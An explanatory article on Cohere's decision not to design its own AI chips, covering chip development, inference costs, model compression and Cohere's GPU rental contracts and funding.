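# Cohere's decision not to build its own AI chips

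## What Aidan Gomez said about chips, and what making one involves

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said on Wednesday 16 September 2026 that the company does not want to build any of its own AI chips. He was speaking with Rachel Metz, an AI reporter at Bloomberg, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. Cohere, based in Toronto, develops large language models, which read and write text, and sells them to businesses and governments. These models run on accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of AI quickly. BetaKit's *Global AI leaders on the agenda at ALL IN 2026*, a sponsored preview, also listed speakers from Nvidia, the dominant seller of accelerators, and Mistral, a French competitor of Cohere.

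BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported the remark the next day in *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won't get into the business of making chips* (2026). Gomez said Cohere would rather stay out of chipmaking "because there's so much more we could do".

That clause is all of the reasoning that BetaKit printed. It is an argument from opportunity cost, since Gomez thinks the money and engineers a chip would require are better used elsewhere. He did not say in the published sentence that a chip would cost too much or fail, and he did not rule one out for good. The headline's "won't" is firmer than his own "don't want to", and Cohere may want a chip in a few years.

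The rest of what BetaKit wrote about chips is the site's own background. It contrasted Cohere with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and explained that a company with its own chips can run its models more cheaply and depend less on Nvidia. These are the usual arguments for making chips, but BetaKit did not report whether Metz raised them with Gomez, so his remark may not have been a reply to them. BetaKit also wrote that all four companies had begun to explore or pursue chips "this year". That is wrong for Google, which has designed its own chips for about a decade. OpenAI has unveiled its first chip, Anthropic is building a chip team, and Mistral is still considering the idea.

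No public recording or transcript of the conversation seems to exist, although the conference sold virtual access for $300, according to the events listing *ALL IN* (GovEvents). Other reporters at the conference led with other news. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) covered Cohere's agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, which was announced the same day. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) covered Gomez's challenge to predictions of AI doom.

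Gomez did talk about computing power that Wednesday, in terms of land and electricity. Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears* quotes him as saying that Canada has space, a cold climate and a mostly clean grid, and could therefore become "the global superpower in computing infrastructure". Three months earlier, he had gone further in an interview with Fortune (2026), calling renting AI from someone else a national security risk and saying of such systems, "You need to fully control it." Fortune explained that this would mean owning, or having some control over, the data centres, the chips inside them and the models. This is slightly at odds with the September remark, but the two can be reconciled, because a government can own every accelerator in its data centre without having had any say in the design. Owning them lets it decide who may use the chips it already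 has, but doesn't guarantee that it will receive more.

### Gomez and Cohere

Gomez is a researcher by background. At Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, he and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models. He started Cohere with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang in September 2019, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The company has customers in finance, healthcare and government. In The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, gave its slogan as "ROI over AGI", meaning return on investment ahead of artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people. Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha still needs regulators' approval. It would create a group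 worth around US$20 billion, according to The Star, with just over 1,000 employees, according to BetaKit. The group wants to sell sovereign AI, which a country or organisation can run under its own legal and practical control.

### From a plan to a working chip

A company can make its own chips without owning a factory, because foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture chips that other companies design. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Nvidia do not have chip factories. So Gomez turned down the job of designing a chip, paying a foundry to produce it and then making it useful.

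Most AI today runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), general-purpose accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers. A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator designed by or for one company to suit its own work. That work consists of training and inference, which put different demands on a chip. Training produces a model by using thousands of closely connected accelerators to adjust its billions of internal numbers, or weights, over weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for training each time it makes a new model, while its inference bill grows with every customer it wins.

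The first step, architecture, has to settle those demands. The architects decide how much of the chip goes to multiplying numbers and how much to storing them, how precisely it represents each number, how fast it can fetch data from memory and how it connects to its neighbours. A rough calculation shows why these choices matter. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, or 100 gigabytes in all, and uses every weight to produce each token, a fragment of a word. If the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, one pass through the weights takes 100/5,000 of a second, or 20 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. Serving many users at once helps, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them, until the multiplying becomes the bottleneck. An architect who knows which models the chip will run, and for how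 many people at a time, can aim to balance memory speed against multiplying capacity rather than waste silicon on a wrong guess.

Detailed design comes next. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, software turns the description into logic gates, and a further stage sets each gate's position on the chip and the route of its wires. Almost all companies get outside help with this work. They license ready-made blocks for standard jobs such as exchanging data with memory, and many hire a design partner, such as Broadcom, to turn their plan into a design a foundry can make.

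Verification runs alongside the design and often takes more work. The team simulates the chip and runs test programs on the simulation to find cases where the circuits give a wrong answer. They check this carefully because nobody can patch a finished circuit like an app. Software can work around some faults, but a bad one means correcting the design and paying the foundry to start again, which causes a delay of several months.

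Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry. Companies like to announce this milestone, but it is easy to overrate because no chip exists yet. The foundry first makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit, and then builds the chip layer by layer on discs of silicon. This takes months. The designers then test the first samples, and volume production starts only once the samples work.

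A processor is of little use for large models without fast memory right next to it. In packaging, the foundry or a specialist firm mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other contractors then put the packaged chips on boards and the boards into servers, with power supplies, cooling and the network that lets thousands of chips work on one model.

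The last step is writing the software. A compiler has to translate each model into instructions for the chip, and engineers write the most heavily used operations by hand as small programs called kernels. Nvidia has been building this kind of software since it launched its CUDA platform in 2007, and a company with a new chip starts with far less. Engineers have to keep doing this work for as long as the chip is in service, because each new type of model requires more of it.

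An AI company with a custom chip typically sets the architecture and writes much of the software itself, because it knows its own models best. It shares detailed design and verification with a partner, taking on more of that work as its team gains experience, and it buys the manufacturing, memory, packaging and most of the server assembly. Getting from the first plan to chips in volume has usually taken two years or more, so the company has to base the architecture on what it expects models to look like by then.

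### Why AI companies want their own chips

Companies that take on all this usually have three motives. One is efficiency. Nvidia designs its GPUs for many kinds of customer, so they carry some circuits that a language model hardly uses, such as those for high-precision arithmetic in scientific simulation. A company designing for itself can leave those out and use the space and electricity for what its models need. It can also co-design the chip and the models it will run, planning them together so that each suits the other. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that working on the model, the kernels and the silicon together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take almost seven doublings, none of which could undo another, so the figure is better read as an upper limit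 than as what a first chip would achieve.

Patel's example also weakens the case for making a chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got some of the benefit of co-design by shaping the "experts" in its model (sub-networks, of which only a few work on any one token) to fit Hopper, a generation of Nvidia GPUs it could buy. The transformer also suits existing chips. In a 2024 interview with the Daily Journal, Gomez said that it relies on operations GPUs are already tailored for, which made it faster and more efficient than what came before. In the same interview, he criticised rival models as so large that their costs "blow up" once real users arrive. A smaller model also makes inference cheaper without a new chip. The efficiency argument for a custom chip therefore depends on how much it improves on the best a company can do with chips already on sale, and that gain is considerably smaller than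 the headline figures.

Avoiding the supplier's profit margin is a separate reason to make a custom chip, because it would save money even if the chip were no better than a GPU. A seller with a gross margin of 75 per cent, which is close to what Nvidia has earned in recent years, charges $40,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to produce. A company that orders its own chips pays closer to $10,000, though still more than that because its design partner also takes a profit. It also bears the whole cost of the design, which Nvidia spreads over all its customers. That cost is about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, so a very large buyer has a strong financial reason to make its own chips, but a small one may save nothing.

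Another reason to build a chip is security of supply. When demand for GPUs exceeds production, Nvidia decides who gets them first, and a customer with no alternative has to wait or pay more. Cohere has had some protection because Nvidia is an investor. Nvidia had already invested by 2023, when Axios asked Gomez in *What they're saying* (2023) whether such deals brought priority for chips. He answered that they were fundamentally traditional investments, but that a close relationship does sometimes get a company prioritised. A custom chip offers firmer protection, as a second source and as something to bargain with. The protection is still partial, because a custom chip generally needs the same few foundries, packaging lines and three memory makers as Nvidia's GPUs. Its owner has to compete for capacity at TSMC, where Nvidia is one of the largest customers and a newcomer with a small order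 has little influence.

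## How Cohere sells its models and why they run on many makers' chips

A custom chip pays off best for a company that runs its own models, because that company keeps what the chip saves on inference. Cohere's customers often run its models themselves through private deployment, using hardware they own or rent. Many of Cohere's customers work in finance and healthcare, where companies often have to keep AI models inside their own systems, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE explained in *Cohere releases a low-cost AI model that requires only two GPUs* (2025).

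### Who pays for what in a private deployment

The customer first chooses where the model will run. Cohere's main product is North, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. In *North 2*, its October 2026 announcement of the latest version, Cohere offers to install the platform in the cloud, on the customer's premises or on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. In the cloud, the software can run in a virtual private cloud, an isolated part of a cloud company's data centre that the customer rents and controls.

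Next the customer gets the files containing the model's weights and the software that loads them and answers requests. This doesn't require a contract for Command A+, Cohere's newest general-purpose model. According to Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026), anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, under a licence that permits commercial use, and run them with open-source programs such as vLLM.

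The customer also provides the hardware, either by buying servers or by renting them by the hour. On one of Microsoft's cloud services, for example, the customer picks the type of GPU, and Command A, an older Cohere model, costs $17.125 per GPU per hour. Command A needs two GPUs, so it costs $34.25 an hour, or about $300,000 for a year of continuous use. The customer pays the same rate even when hardly anyone is using the model. A customer that runs servers on its own premises also pays for electricity, cooling and staff.

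Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, called this a "fundamental difference" between Cohere and its competitors in September 2025. He said that Cohere pays for the computing power to train its models but does not cover its customers' full compute cost, according to BetaKit's *Cohere's new CFO on carving out space in a crowded AI market*. The word "full" leaves open the possibility that Cohere pays in some cases. Gomez told The Information that Cohere's gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, are "much closer to traditional software sales" than to those of bigger AI developers. Software companies have high margins because one more copy costs them almost nothing, and a company that paid for all its customers' inference would struggle to match them. The two accounts are consistent, but both come from Cohere executives and neither includes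 a figure.

If Chadwick is right, much of the saving from a cheaper inference chip would go to Cohere's customers. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on accelerators to run a Cohere model, and a custom chip could do the same work for $600,000. The bank would save $400,000, and Cohere's costs would not change. Cohere could try to capture some of that saving by charging more for the model or selling the chip at a profit, but it would then be in the hardware business and have to finance inventory and replace broken servers.

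The bank would also have to buy the chip, and it has good reasons not to. It may already own GPUs, and it may want to run other companies' models too. Riley (2026) reported in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* that North lets administrators assign their teams models from outside Cohere. A GPU can run all of these models, while a chip that suited only Cohere's would lose most of its value if the bank changed supplier.

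### Supporting more than one maker

On the podcast *20VC with Harry Stebbings* in 2024, Gomez gave a related reason for working with several chipmakers. According to BetaKit's summary, he said Cohere had relationships with both Nvidia and AMD and needed to support customers who wanted to run their models on a range of platforms. He said this two years before he ruled out making chips, and the summary does not connect the two subjects. But his reason explains why a single in-house chip would be an awkward fit, since Cohere's customers choose the hardware and do not all choose the same kind.

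At an AMD event in June 2025, Cohere said that customers had deployed its Command models on the MI300X, a GPU that AMD launched in late 2023, according to CRN's *AMD Lands Deal For AI Provider Cohere*. That September, AMD (2025) announced that customers could run North, Command A and Command A's image-reading and translation versions on its Instinct GPUs, the range that includes the MI300X. AMD also said it would use North in its own business, which makes it a customer of Cohere as well as a supplier to Cohere's customers. It praised the total cost of running Cohere's models on its chips but gave no speeds or prices, so the announcement is good evidence that the models work on AMD hardware but weak evidence of how well they perform.

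Cohere still prioritizes Nvidia. The minimum hardware Cohere lists for Command A+ is all Nvidia GPUs, and it trained the model using a set of Nvidia's software libraries. Riley also reported that Cohere was counting on its work with Nvidia to make North cheaper to run.

Supporting a second maker's chips takes a lot of engineering work, mainly because of the kernels. Any accelerator with enough memory can hold a model's weights, but a fast kernel cuts them into blocks that fit one chip's internal memory and feeds them to its multiplying circuits in an order that suits that chip, so it may run slowly on another maker's chip, or not at all. Engineers also need different software to pass data between accelerators when a model is too big for one.

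A compiler can do part of this work. Cohere trained Command A with its own framework, which it built on JAX, Google's software for numerical computing. JAX's compiler can produce code for several makers' accelerators, but it cannot add circuits that a chip lacks, and chips differ in the number formats they handle. Nvidia's A100 handles 16-bit numbers, the later H100 added an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, and the B200 added a 4-bit one, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025). *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) compared the A100 and H100 and found that some methods of compressing a model worked only on the H100, because they depend on FP8 arithmetic. A supplier whose customers own both chips has to prepare and maintain more than one version of a model.

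Supporting many chips also means more testing. Chips may add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently, and a tiny discrepancy can change which word a model picks, so engineers have to check the answers as well as the speed. Cohere publishes Command A+ in three number formats. On four types of GPU, such as the A100, H100, B200 and MI300X, that makes up to twelve combinations, and each update to the serving software is a reason to retest them. Even switching between one maker's chips can cause problems. When Cohere was preparing to use Nvidia's GB200, which pairs GPUs with an Arm-based main processor, it first tried its software on an earlier Arm-based system. CoreWeave, which rented Cohere the machines, reports in its case study *Cohere Accelerates Training of North, Agentic AI for Enterprise* that this test turned up "surprises" Cohere had to fix.

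A custom chip would add to this work. Cohere's customers would still own Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so Cohere would have to keep its existing kernels up to date and write another set for its own chip. AMD worked with Cohere to tune its models because AMD wants to sell GPUs, but no other company would have a reason to help tune them for Cohere's chip.

### How a small model does part of a chip's job

A company that runs a model on its own servers cares a lot about how many accelerators it has to buy. Cohere can reduce that number by changing the model. In the technical report *Command A* (2025), it described a model with 111 billion parameters, or weights, that runs on just two A100s or H100s. If each weight takes one byte, the arithmetic is:

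- weights: 111 billion × 1 byte = 111 GB
- memory in two 80 GB GPUs: 160 GB
- memory left over: 160 − 111 = 49 GB

The assumption of one byte per weight is probably right, because at two bytes each the weights would take 222 GB and would not fit. The calculation also requires the 80 GB version of the A100, which Nvidia sold alongside a 40 GB version.

The model needs much of the remaining 49 GB for its KV cache, the intermediate results it stores for every token it reads or writes while answering a request. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. In the comparison of the A100 and H100, a model with 13 billion weights left about 12 GB for the cache on an A100 with the weights in 16 bits, and about 30 GB with them compressed to 4 bits. The same GPU could then handle about two and a half times as much text at once.

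Cohere designed Command A to need less of this memory. Its attention layers relate each token to others in the text, but three in every four of them cover only a limited window of preceding text, so they can discard older results. If the window were 4,000 tokens and the document 100,000, those layers would keep only 4 per cent of what a full layer keeps, and the whole cache would shrink to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 28 per cent of its normal size. A chip designer would have to add a lot of expensive memory to get the same effect.

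Like DeepSeek, Cohere adapted its work to a chip it could buy. It used the H100's FP8 circuits to speed up training, and found that training entirely in FP8 made the model slightly but noticeably worse. Starting with some steps in a 16-bit format brought the quality back into the range of a model trained wholly in 16 bits.

Some of Cohere's efficiency claims need qualifying. It reported that Command A could produce up to 156 tokens a second, but two H100s could not ordinarily do that for a single user. Each H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so the pair could read the model's 111 GB of weights about 60 times a second, producing one token each time. Cohere may have used more GPUs, added up the output for several users or used speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Cohere also said that competing models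 can need up to 32 GPUs, as SiliconANGLE reported, but that is the top of the range. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Cohere compared with its own, has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each would just fit in nine 80 GB GPUs.

Cohere's current flagship is Command A+, released on 20 May 2026. Cohere calls it the last model in the Command A family and says it needs at least one B200 or two H100s. It has 218 billion weights, almost twice as many as Command A, and fits on that hardware because Cohere compressed most of them to 4 bits (half a byte) each. The weights would take about 109 GB if all of them were compressed, but they take somewhat more because, according to VentureBeat, Cohere compressed only the experts and kept the attention layers at full precision.

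The figures below show how the number format affects the memory and number of GPUs needed to run North Small Translate, a Cohere translation model that also has 218 billion weights. The GPU counts are Cohere's suggestions in its release notes, *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*, and the memory figures follow from the number of weights.

| Number format of the weights | Memory for the weights | Suggested H100s | Memory left over |
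|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 (640 GB) | 204 GB |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 (320 GB) | 102 GB |
| 4-bit | about 109 GB | 2 (160 GB) | about 51 GB |

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the hardware it needs by three quarters, and customers get that saving on GPUs already on sale. The gain in speed depends on the chip. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it must convert the weights to a longer format before multiplying them. It still saves memory, but it can't do the faster 4-bit arithmetic that the B200 can.

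Command A+ also does less work per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's, and uses only 25 billion of its weights for each token, where Command A uses all 111 billion. Cohere measured a speed gain of up to 63 per cent over Command A Reasoning, a version of the older model, with both in the same number format. That gain is much smaller than the more than fourfold drop in weights used per token. One likely reason is that when many people use the model at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the GPUs still read most of the weights. The 4-bit format added another 47 per cent to the speed. Cohere made these measurements on a server with eight B200s, so a customer with the minimum hardware shouldn't expect the same speeds.

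A small model only saves money if it is good enough for the job. Command A+ scored 25 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of difficult command-line tasks, up from its predecessor's 3 per cent. It still fails most of the tasks. That may not matter much for searching a bank's documents or summarising reports, but a customer who needs the hardest work done may have to pay for a bigger model.

### Where Cohere does pay for inference

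Cohere also runs models for customers itself. Its oldest such service is shared between customers and charges by the token. Cohere's *Command A* documentation lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a server that produced 1,000 tokens a second would bring in $36 an hour from output. If demand halved, it would bring in $18, but the accelerators would cost Cohere the same. With this service, Cohere pays for inference, takes the risk of idle hardware and would keep the savings from a cheaper chip.

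In January 2026 Cohere added Model Vault, which gives each customer its own isolated servers that Cohere manages. In *Introducing Model Vault* (2026), Cohere wrote that it would take on the "full operational burden" of inference, including finding the capacity, so that customers no longer had to buy or operate GPUs. It passes the cost on through an hourly charge, now based on the number of GPUs. An earlier price list, *Standard Vault Pricing*, gave hourly rates of $40 for each running copy of Command A and $57.50 for Command A+. If a cheaper accelerator did the same work and Cohere charged customers the same price, Cohere would keep the difference.

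Even so, a custom chip would be hard to introduce in Model Vault. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, customers choose which GPU their model runs on, and they can choose models from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and others as well as Cohere's. A chip designed around Cohere's own models might run other companies' models badly. Model Vault also has an encrypted version, which protects data even while the model is processing it. The accelerator has to support this, so customers using that version would have to stay on GPUs unless Cohere's chip supported it too.

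The case against Cohere building its own chip depends heavily on how much of its business is private deployment and how much it hosts, and Cohere does not appear to have published that split. Chadwick made his statement four months before Cohere launched Model Vault. At the launch, Cohere said that managing infrastructure was a growing barrier for many companies, and it cited a McKinsey projection that inference will make up most AI computing by the end of the decade. If many customers have Cohere manage their infrastructure, it will pay for much more inference than it did when Chadwick spoke, and a cheaper chip will be worth more to it.

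## Where Cohere gets its computing power

Cohere needs computing power to train its models and to run the ones it hosts for customers. In each of its known deals, it rents accelerators that another company owns.

Cohere started out on Google's custom chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and signed a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud in November 2021 to train on them. By the time it released Command A in 2025, it was training on Nvidia's H100s. Switching was fairly cheap because Cohere rented its computing power, and it would have been harder if the company had paid to design its own chip.

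In December 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million, about US$170 million at the time, from a C$2 billion programme to expand AI computing in Canada. The money was to help Cohere buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company that rents out access to GPUs in data centres.

### The BUZZ HPC contract and the price of a GPU

The next deal, announced on 18 June 2026, involved more Canadian companies. Bell Canada, a telecommunications company, provides the building and the network, according to Bell Canada's *Landmark deal to further advance sovereign AI in Canada* (2026). Hypertec builds the servers in Canada, and BUZZ HPC, a subsidiary of the bitcoin miner HIVE, runs them as a GPU cloud. Cohere supplies the models. Nvidia still designs the GPUs, and TSMC makes them.

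BUZZ HPC will install 2,304 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs at Bell's site in Merritt, British Columbia, under a three-year contract worth about $220 million, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Signs $220M AI Cloud Deal With Bell, Cohere* (2026). HIVE is buying the GPUs, which come in GB200 NVL72 racks of 72 each, so there should be 32 racks. Mugglehead, a Canadian business news site, gives the contract's value in US dollars. The same figure in Canadian dollars would be worth over a quarter less. The Energy Mag names both Bell and Cohere as HIVE's partners in the deal, so Cohere may not be paying the whole amount.

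The price per GPU follows from these figures:

- $220 million ÷ 2,304 GPUs = about $95,500 per GPU over three years
- $95,500 ÷ 3 = about $31,800 a year
- $31,800 ÷ 8,760 hours = about $3.63 an hour

Two other contracts from the same summer suggest that this price was ordinary. Georgia CEO's *QumulusAI Signs More Than $124 Million in AI Inference Infrastructure Agreements* (2026) covers deals between an American provider and two companies that run open models for others. w.media's *HIVE's BUZZ HPC secures five-year, US$ 350 million AI infrastructure deal* (2026) describes a contract between BUZZ HPC and an unnamed large company.

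| Contract | GPUs | Term | Value | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZZ HPC, Bell and Cohere, June 2026 | 2,304 GB200 | 3 years | about $220 million | $3.63 |
| QumulusAI, June 2026 | 1,280 Blackwell | 3 years | over $124 million | $3.69 |
| BUZZ HPC and unnamed customer, August 2026 | 2,016 GB300 | 5 years | $350 million | $3.96 |

The GB300 is a newer and faster GPU than the GB200, so its higher price doesn't show that rents were rising.

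A rent like this usually covers much more than the GPU. Quartr's *Boost Run (BRUN) Investor presentation summary* (2026) lists what Boost Run, another of Cohere's suppliers, provides: GPUs, servers with ordinary processors, shared storage and managed Kubernetes (software that assigns jobs to machines). The provider normally also pays for the building, electricity, cooling and network, and replaces broken parts. The customer pays for every hour of the term, even when the GPUs are idle, and employs its own engineers.

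Electricity is probably a small part of the price. BUZZ HPC has secured 6.5 megawatts at Merritt, according to Bell Canada's announcement of the two companies' expanded partnership. If the 2,304 GPUs used all of it, each would use 2.8 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 20 cents an hour, or about 5 per cent of the $3.63 price. A custom chip that used half the electricity would therefore save Cohere very little, unless it was also cheaper to buy or did more work.

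Equipment is the biggest cost. Boost Run told investors that its contracts bring in 1.2 to 1.4 times what it spends on equipment and other capital costs. If BUZZ HPC has a similar ratio, between $2.60 and $3.00 of the hourly price pays for hardware. That amount includes networking, storage and ordinary processors, which Cohere would still need if it built its own chips.

Cohere apparently intends to use at least some of the Merritt capacity for customers. It will operate its language models through Bell's data centres, according to CFJC Today's *Bell, Cohere sign deal to operate models using Bell AI Fabric infrastructure* (2026). Michael Pelosi, Cohere's country manager for Canada, called the deal "another way to support customers in Canada" (Hudes, The Canadian Press, 2026). In this kind of business, Cohere, rather than its customer, would benefit from cheaper inference. But Cohere has agreed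 to a three-year term, so a cheaper chip would not reduce this bill before the middle of 2029.

### The Boost Run contract

Cohere's largest known contract is with Boost Run, an American GPU cloud provider founded in 2024. It is worth $525.6 million, and each rack stays under contract for about five years, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*, published in October 2026. The amount is almost certainly in US dollars, the currency Boost Run uses to report its results. The companies have not said which data centres they will use, but all the Boost Run sites that Compute Forecast lists are in the United States. This capacity may therefore suit training better than serving customers who need their data to stay in Canada.

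The number of GPUs is also unknown, but the total gives some indication of it. Five years is 43,800 hours, so $525.6 million works out to exactly $12,000 an hour. Such a round number suggests that the companies agreed on a price per GPU-hour and multiplied it by the number of GPUs and hours. For example, 3,000 GPUs at $4 an hour each would give this total, as would 2,400 at $5, but $4 is closer to the prices in the table.

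Cohere expects to start accepting the equipment in the second quarter of 2027, and the term begins then. If Boost Run has not delivered a minimum amount by 15 July 2027, 15 days after the quarter ends, Cohere can cancel and get back everything it has prepaid. Cohere can't use this right if Boost Run has delivered the minimum but some racks are late.

The protection matters because the contract is very large for Boost Run. It would bring in about $26 million a quarter, while Boost Run's revenue in its most recent quarter was about $31 million. At its usual ratio of contract value to capital spending, Boost Run would have to spend between $375 million and $440 million to fulfil the contract. Cohere's prepayments can help fund this, but they also expose Cohere to some risk, because Boost Run might struggle to refund the money if it had spent it on servers and then run into trouble. Even with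 a refund, Cohere would have to look for replacement GPUs in the summer of 2027, probably at short notice.

Lenders were already nervous about companies that rent out GPUs. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the financing of AI data centres, reported in October that shares in CoreWeave and two similar companies had fallen by 15 to 20 per cent in a week. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds had passed 15 per cent, meaning investors wanted a very high return for lending to it. Cohere avoids the cost of buying GPUs by renting them, but it depends on suppliers that have to raise the money to buy them.

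From mid-2027, the BUZZ HPC and Boost Run contracts will together cost Cohere about $178 million a year if it pays both in full. Its total computing bill would be at least that much, since it has other suppliers. Humain, a Saudi AI company, has agreed to provide dedicated capacity that should be running by the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East*.

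### Why a custom chip would not cure a shortage

Even with these contracts, Cohere struggles every day to get enough computing power to operate, Gomez said in November 2026. He rejected the idea that the industry was building too much AI infrastructure, saying that computing power is in severely short supply and that the industry needs more energy, facilities and chips. The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui reported his remarks in *Cohere CEO称获取算力仍困难重重 反驳AI基建过度之忧* (2026).

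Gomez had an interest in saying this, because he had just raised money partly to pay for computing. But the dates of Cohere's contracts support his claim. Cohere signed with Boost Run in the autumn of 2026 for equipment that will start to arrive the following spring at the earliest, and it may wait until the end of 2027 for Humain's. The prices in the table are weaker evidence, since they don't show that Cohere pays more than other customers.

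Gomez is more optimistic about energy and facilities, at least in Canada. On 14 September, two days before his remark about chips, he told an investment conference in Toronto that Canada could gain leverage abroad by supplying computing power to the world, according to BetaKit's *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez says Canada could become a data centre superpower* (2026). He said Canada would first have to address valid public concerns about water, energy and carbon emissions. Cohere had just signed federal principles on responsible data centre development, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. Canada can supply land and electricity, but it has no foundry that can make advanced accelerators.

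Cohere would also need a foundry to make any chip it designed, and it would be a small customer. A disc of silicon 30 centimetres across has room for roughly 60 of the largest processors. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs uses two, so a disc yields about 30 GPUs before defects. Replacing the BUZZ HPC GPUs and perhaps 3,000 at Boost Run would take fewer than 200 discs, or a few hundred after allowing for defects. TSMC processes more than 15 million discs a year in total. It might easily fit in an order of Cohere's size, especially through a design partner that had already reserved capacity, but it would have no strong reason to put that order ahead of Nvidia's.

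Packaging capacity is a tighter limit. TSMC's main process for joining processors to high-bandwidth memory is called CoWoS. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60 per cent of the industry's CoWoS capacity in 2026. A company using the same process for a new chip would have to compete with Google, AMD and others for the rest.

Each GB200 GPU has eight stacks of memory, so the Merritt cluster alone needs 18,432 stacks. Custom chips with the same amount of memory would need just as many, from the same three makers, however good their processors were. SK Hynix, the largest of the three, said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026.

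A designer can avoid this kind of memory by putting all the memory on the processor itself, as the American chip company Groq did. This makes the chip very fast but leaves it with only 230 megabytes. Command A+ takes up at least 109 gigabytes in its 4-bit form, so it would need more than 470 of these chips, compared with one B200. Cheaper types of memory hold more, but they would slow the model down.

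A custom chip could still help as a second source if TSMC had spare capacity and Nvidia was favouring other customers. If electricity was the limit, a chip that did more work per watt would provide more computing power from the same data centre. But a custom chip wouldn't help soon in either case, because a design begun in September 2026 would be unlikely to reach volume production before late 2028. Cohere would still be paying for the GPUs from both BUZZ HPC and Boost Run at that point.

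### The Series E round and Nvidia's stake

Cohere now has much more money to spend on computing. On 29 October 2026 it announced the first close of its Series E, a funding round with a target of C$7 billion, and gave its valuation as C$35.7 billion (Cohere, 2026). *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere's record C$7bn Series E* reports that Bloomberg put the valuation at US$20.5 billion before the new money (Dina, 2026). Cohere's figure is higher because it counts the full target as raised. Adding that target, about US$5 billion, to Bloomberg's figure gives US$25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at C$1.40 to the US dollar.

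Cohere has not said how much it has raised. Chadwick, the finance chief, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", which taken literally means more than US$2.5 billion. The companies of Schwarz Group, a European retailer, lead the round with US$600 million. *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reported that the Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion. That is almost seven times its 2024 grant, and this time the government gets shares in return. Bell, already Cohere's customer and data centre supplier, is also investing through its venture arm.

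The clearest stated use of the money is computing. Cohere will invest about US$1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, slightly more than the US$1.14 billion that Ottawa is putting in. Dina does not say whether Cohere will buy equipment or rent it. At the BUZZ HPC price, US$1.2 billion would pay for about 9,400 GPUs for four years. Cohere may also spend some of the round on acquisitions, since it made four in 2026, all in Europe, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026).

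Nvidia again invested in Cohere in the September 2025 round that valued the company at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). AMD's venture arm has also invested, so both of the main GPU makers own part of Cohere.

No published account appears to link Nvidia's stake to Cohere's decision not to build its own chips. The only reason BetaKit quoted from Gomez was that Cohere has better things to do. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Parekh notes, and both are working on their own chips, so taking Nvidia's money doesn't prevent a company from designing one. The stake could still have an indirect effect, because a customer that gets priority from Nvidia has less need for a second supplier. In the November remarks that Gelonghui reported, Gomez also said it would be a huge blow if Jensen Huang were forced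 out as Nvidia's chief executive.

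## Google: a decade of designing its own chips

When Gomez said in September 2026 that Cohere did not want to build chips, Google had been designing them for 13 years. BetaKit's phrase "this year" is accurate only for Google's latest chips, the eighth generation of its TPUs. Cohere trained its models on earlier TPUs before it moved to Nvidia.

Google first considered special hardware for its data centres in 2006 but decided against it, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the paper in which Google's engineers described the first TPU. Few applications would have used such hardware, and Google could run them almost for free on the spare capacity of its ordinary servers. Cohere may also have few applications for such hardware today, but unlike Google in 2006, it is short of computing power.

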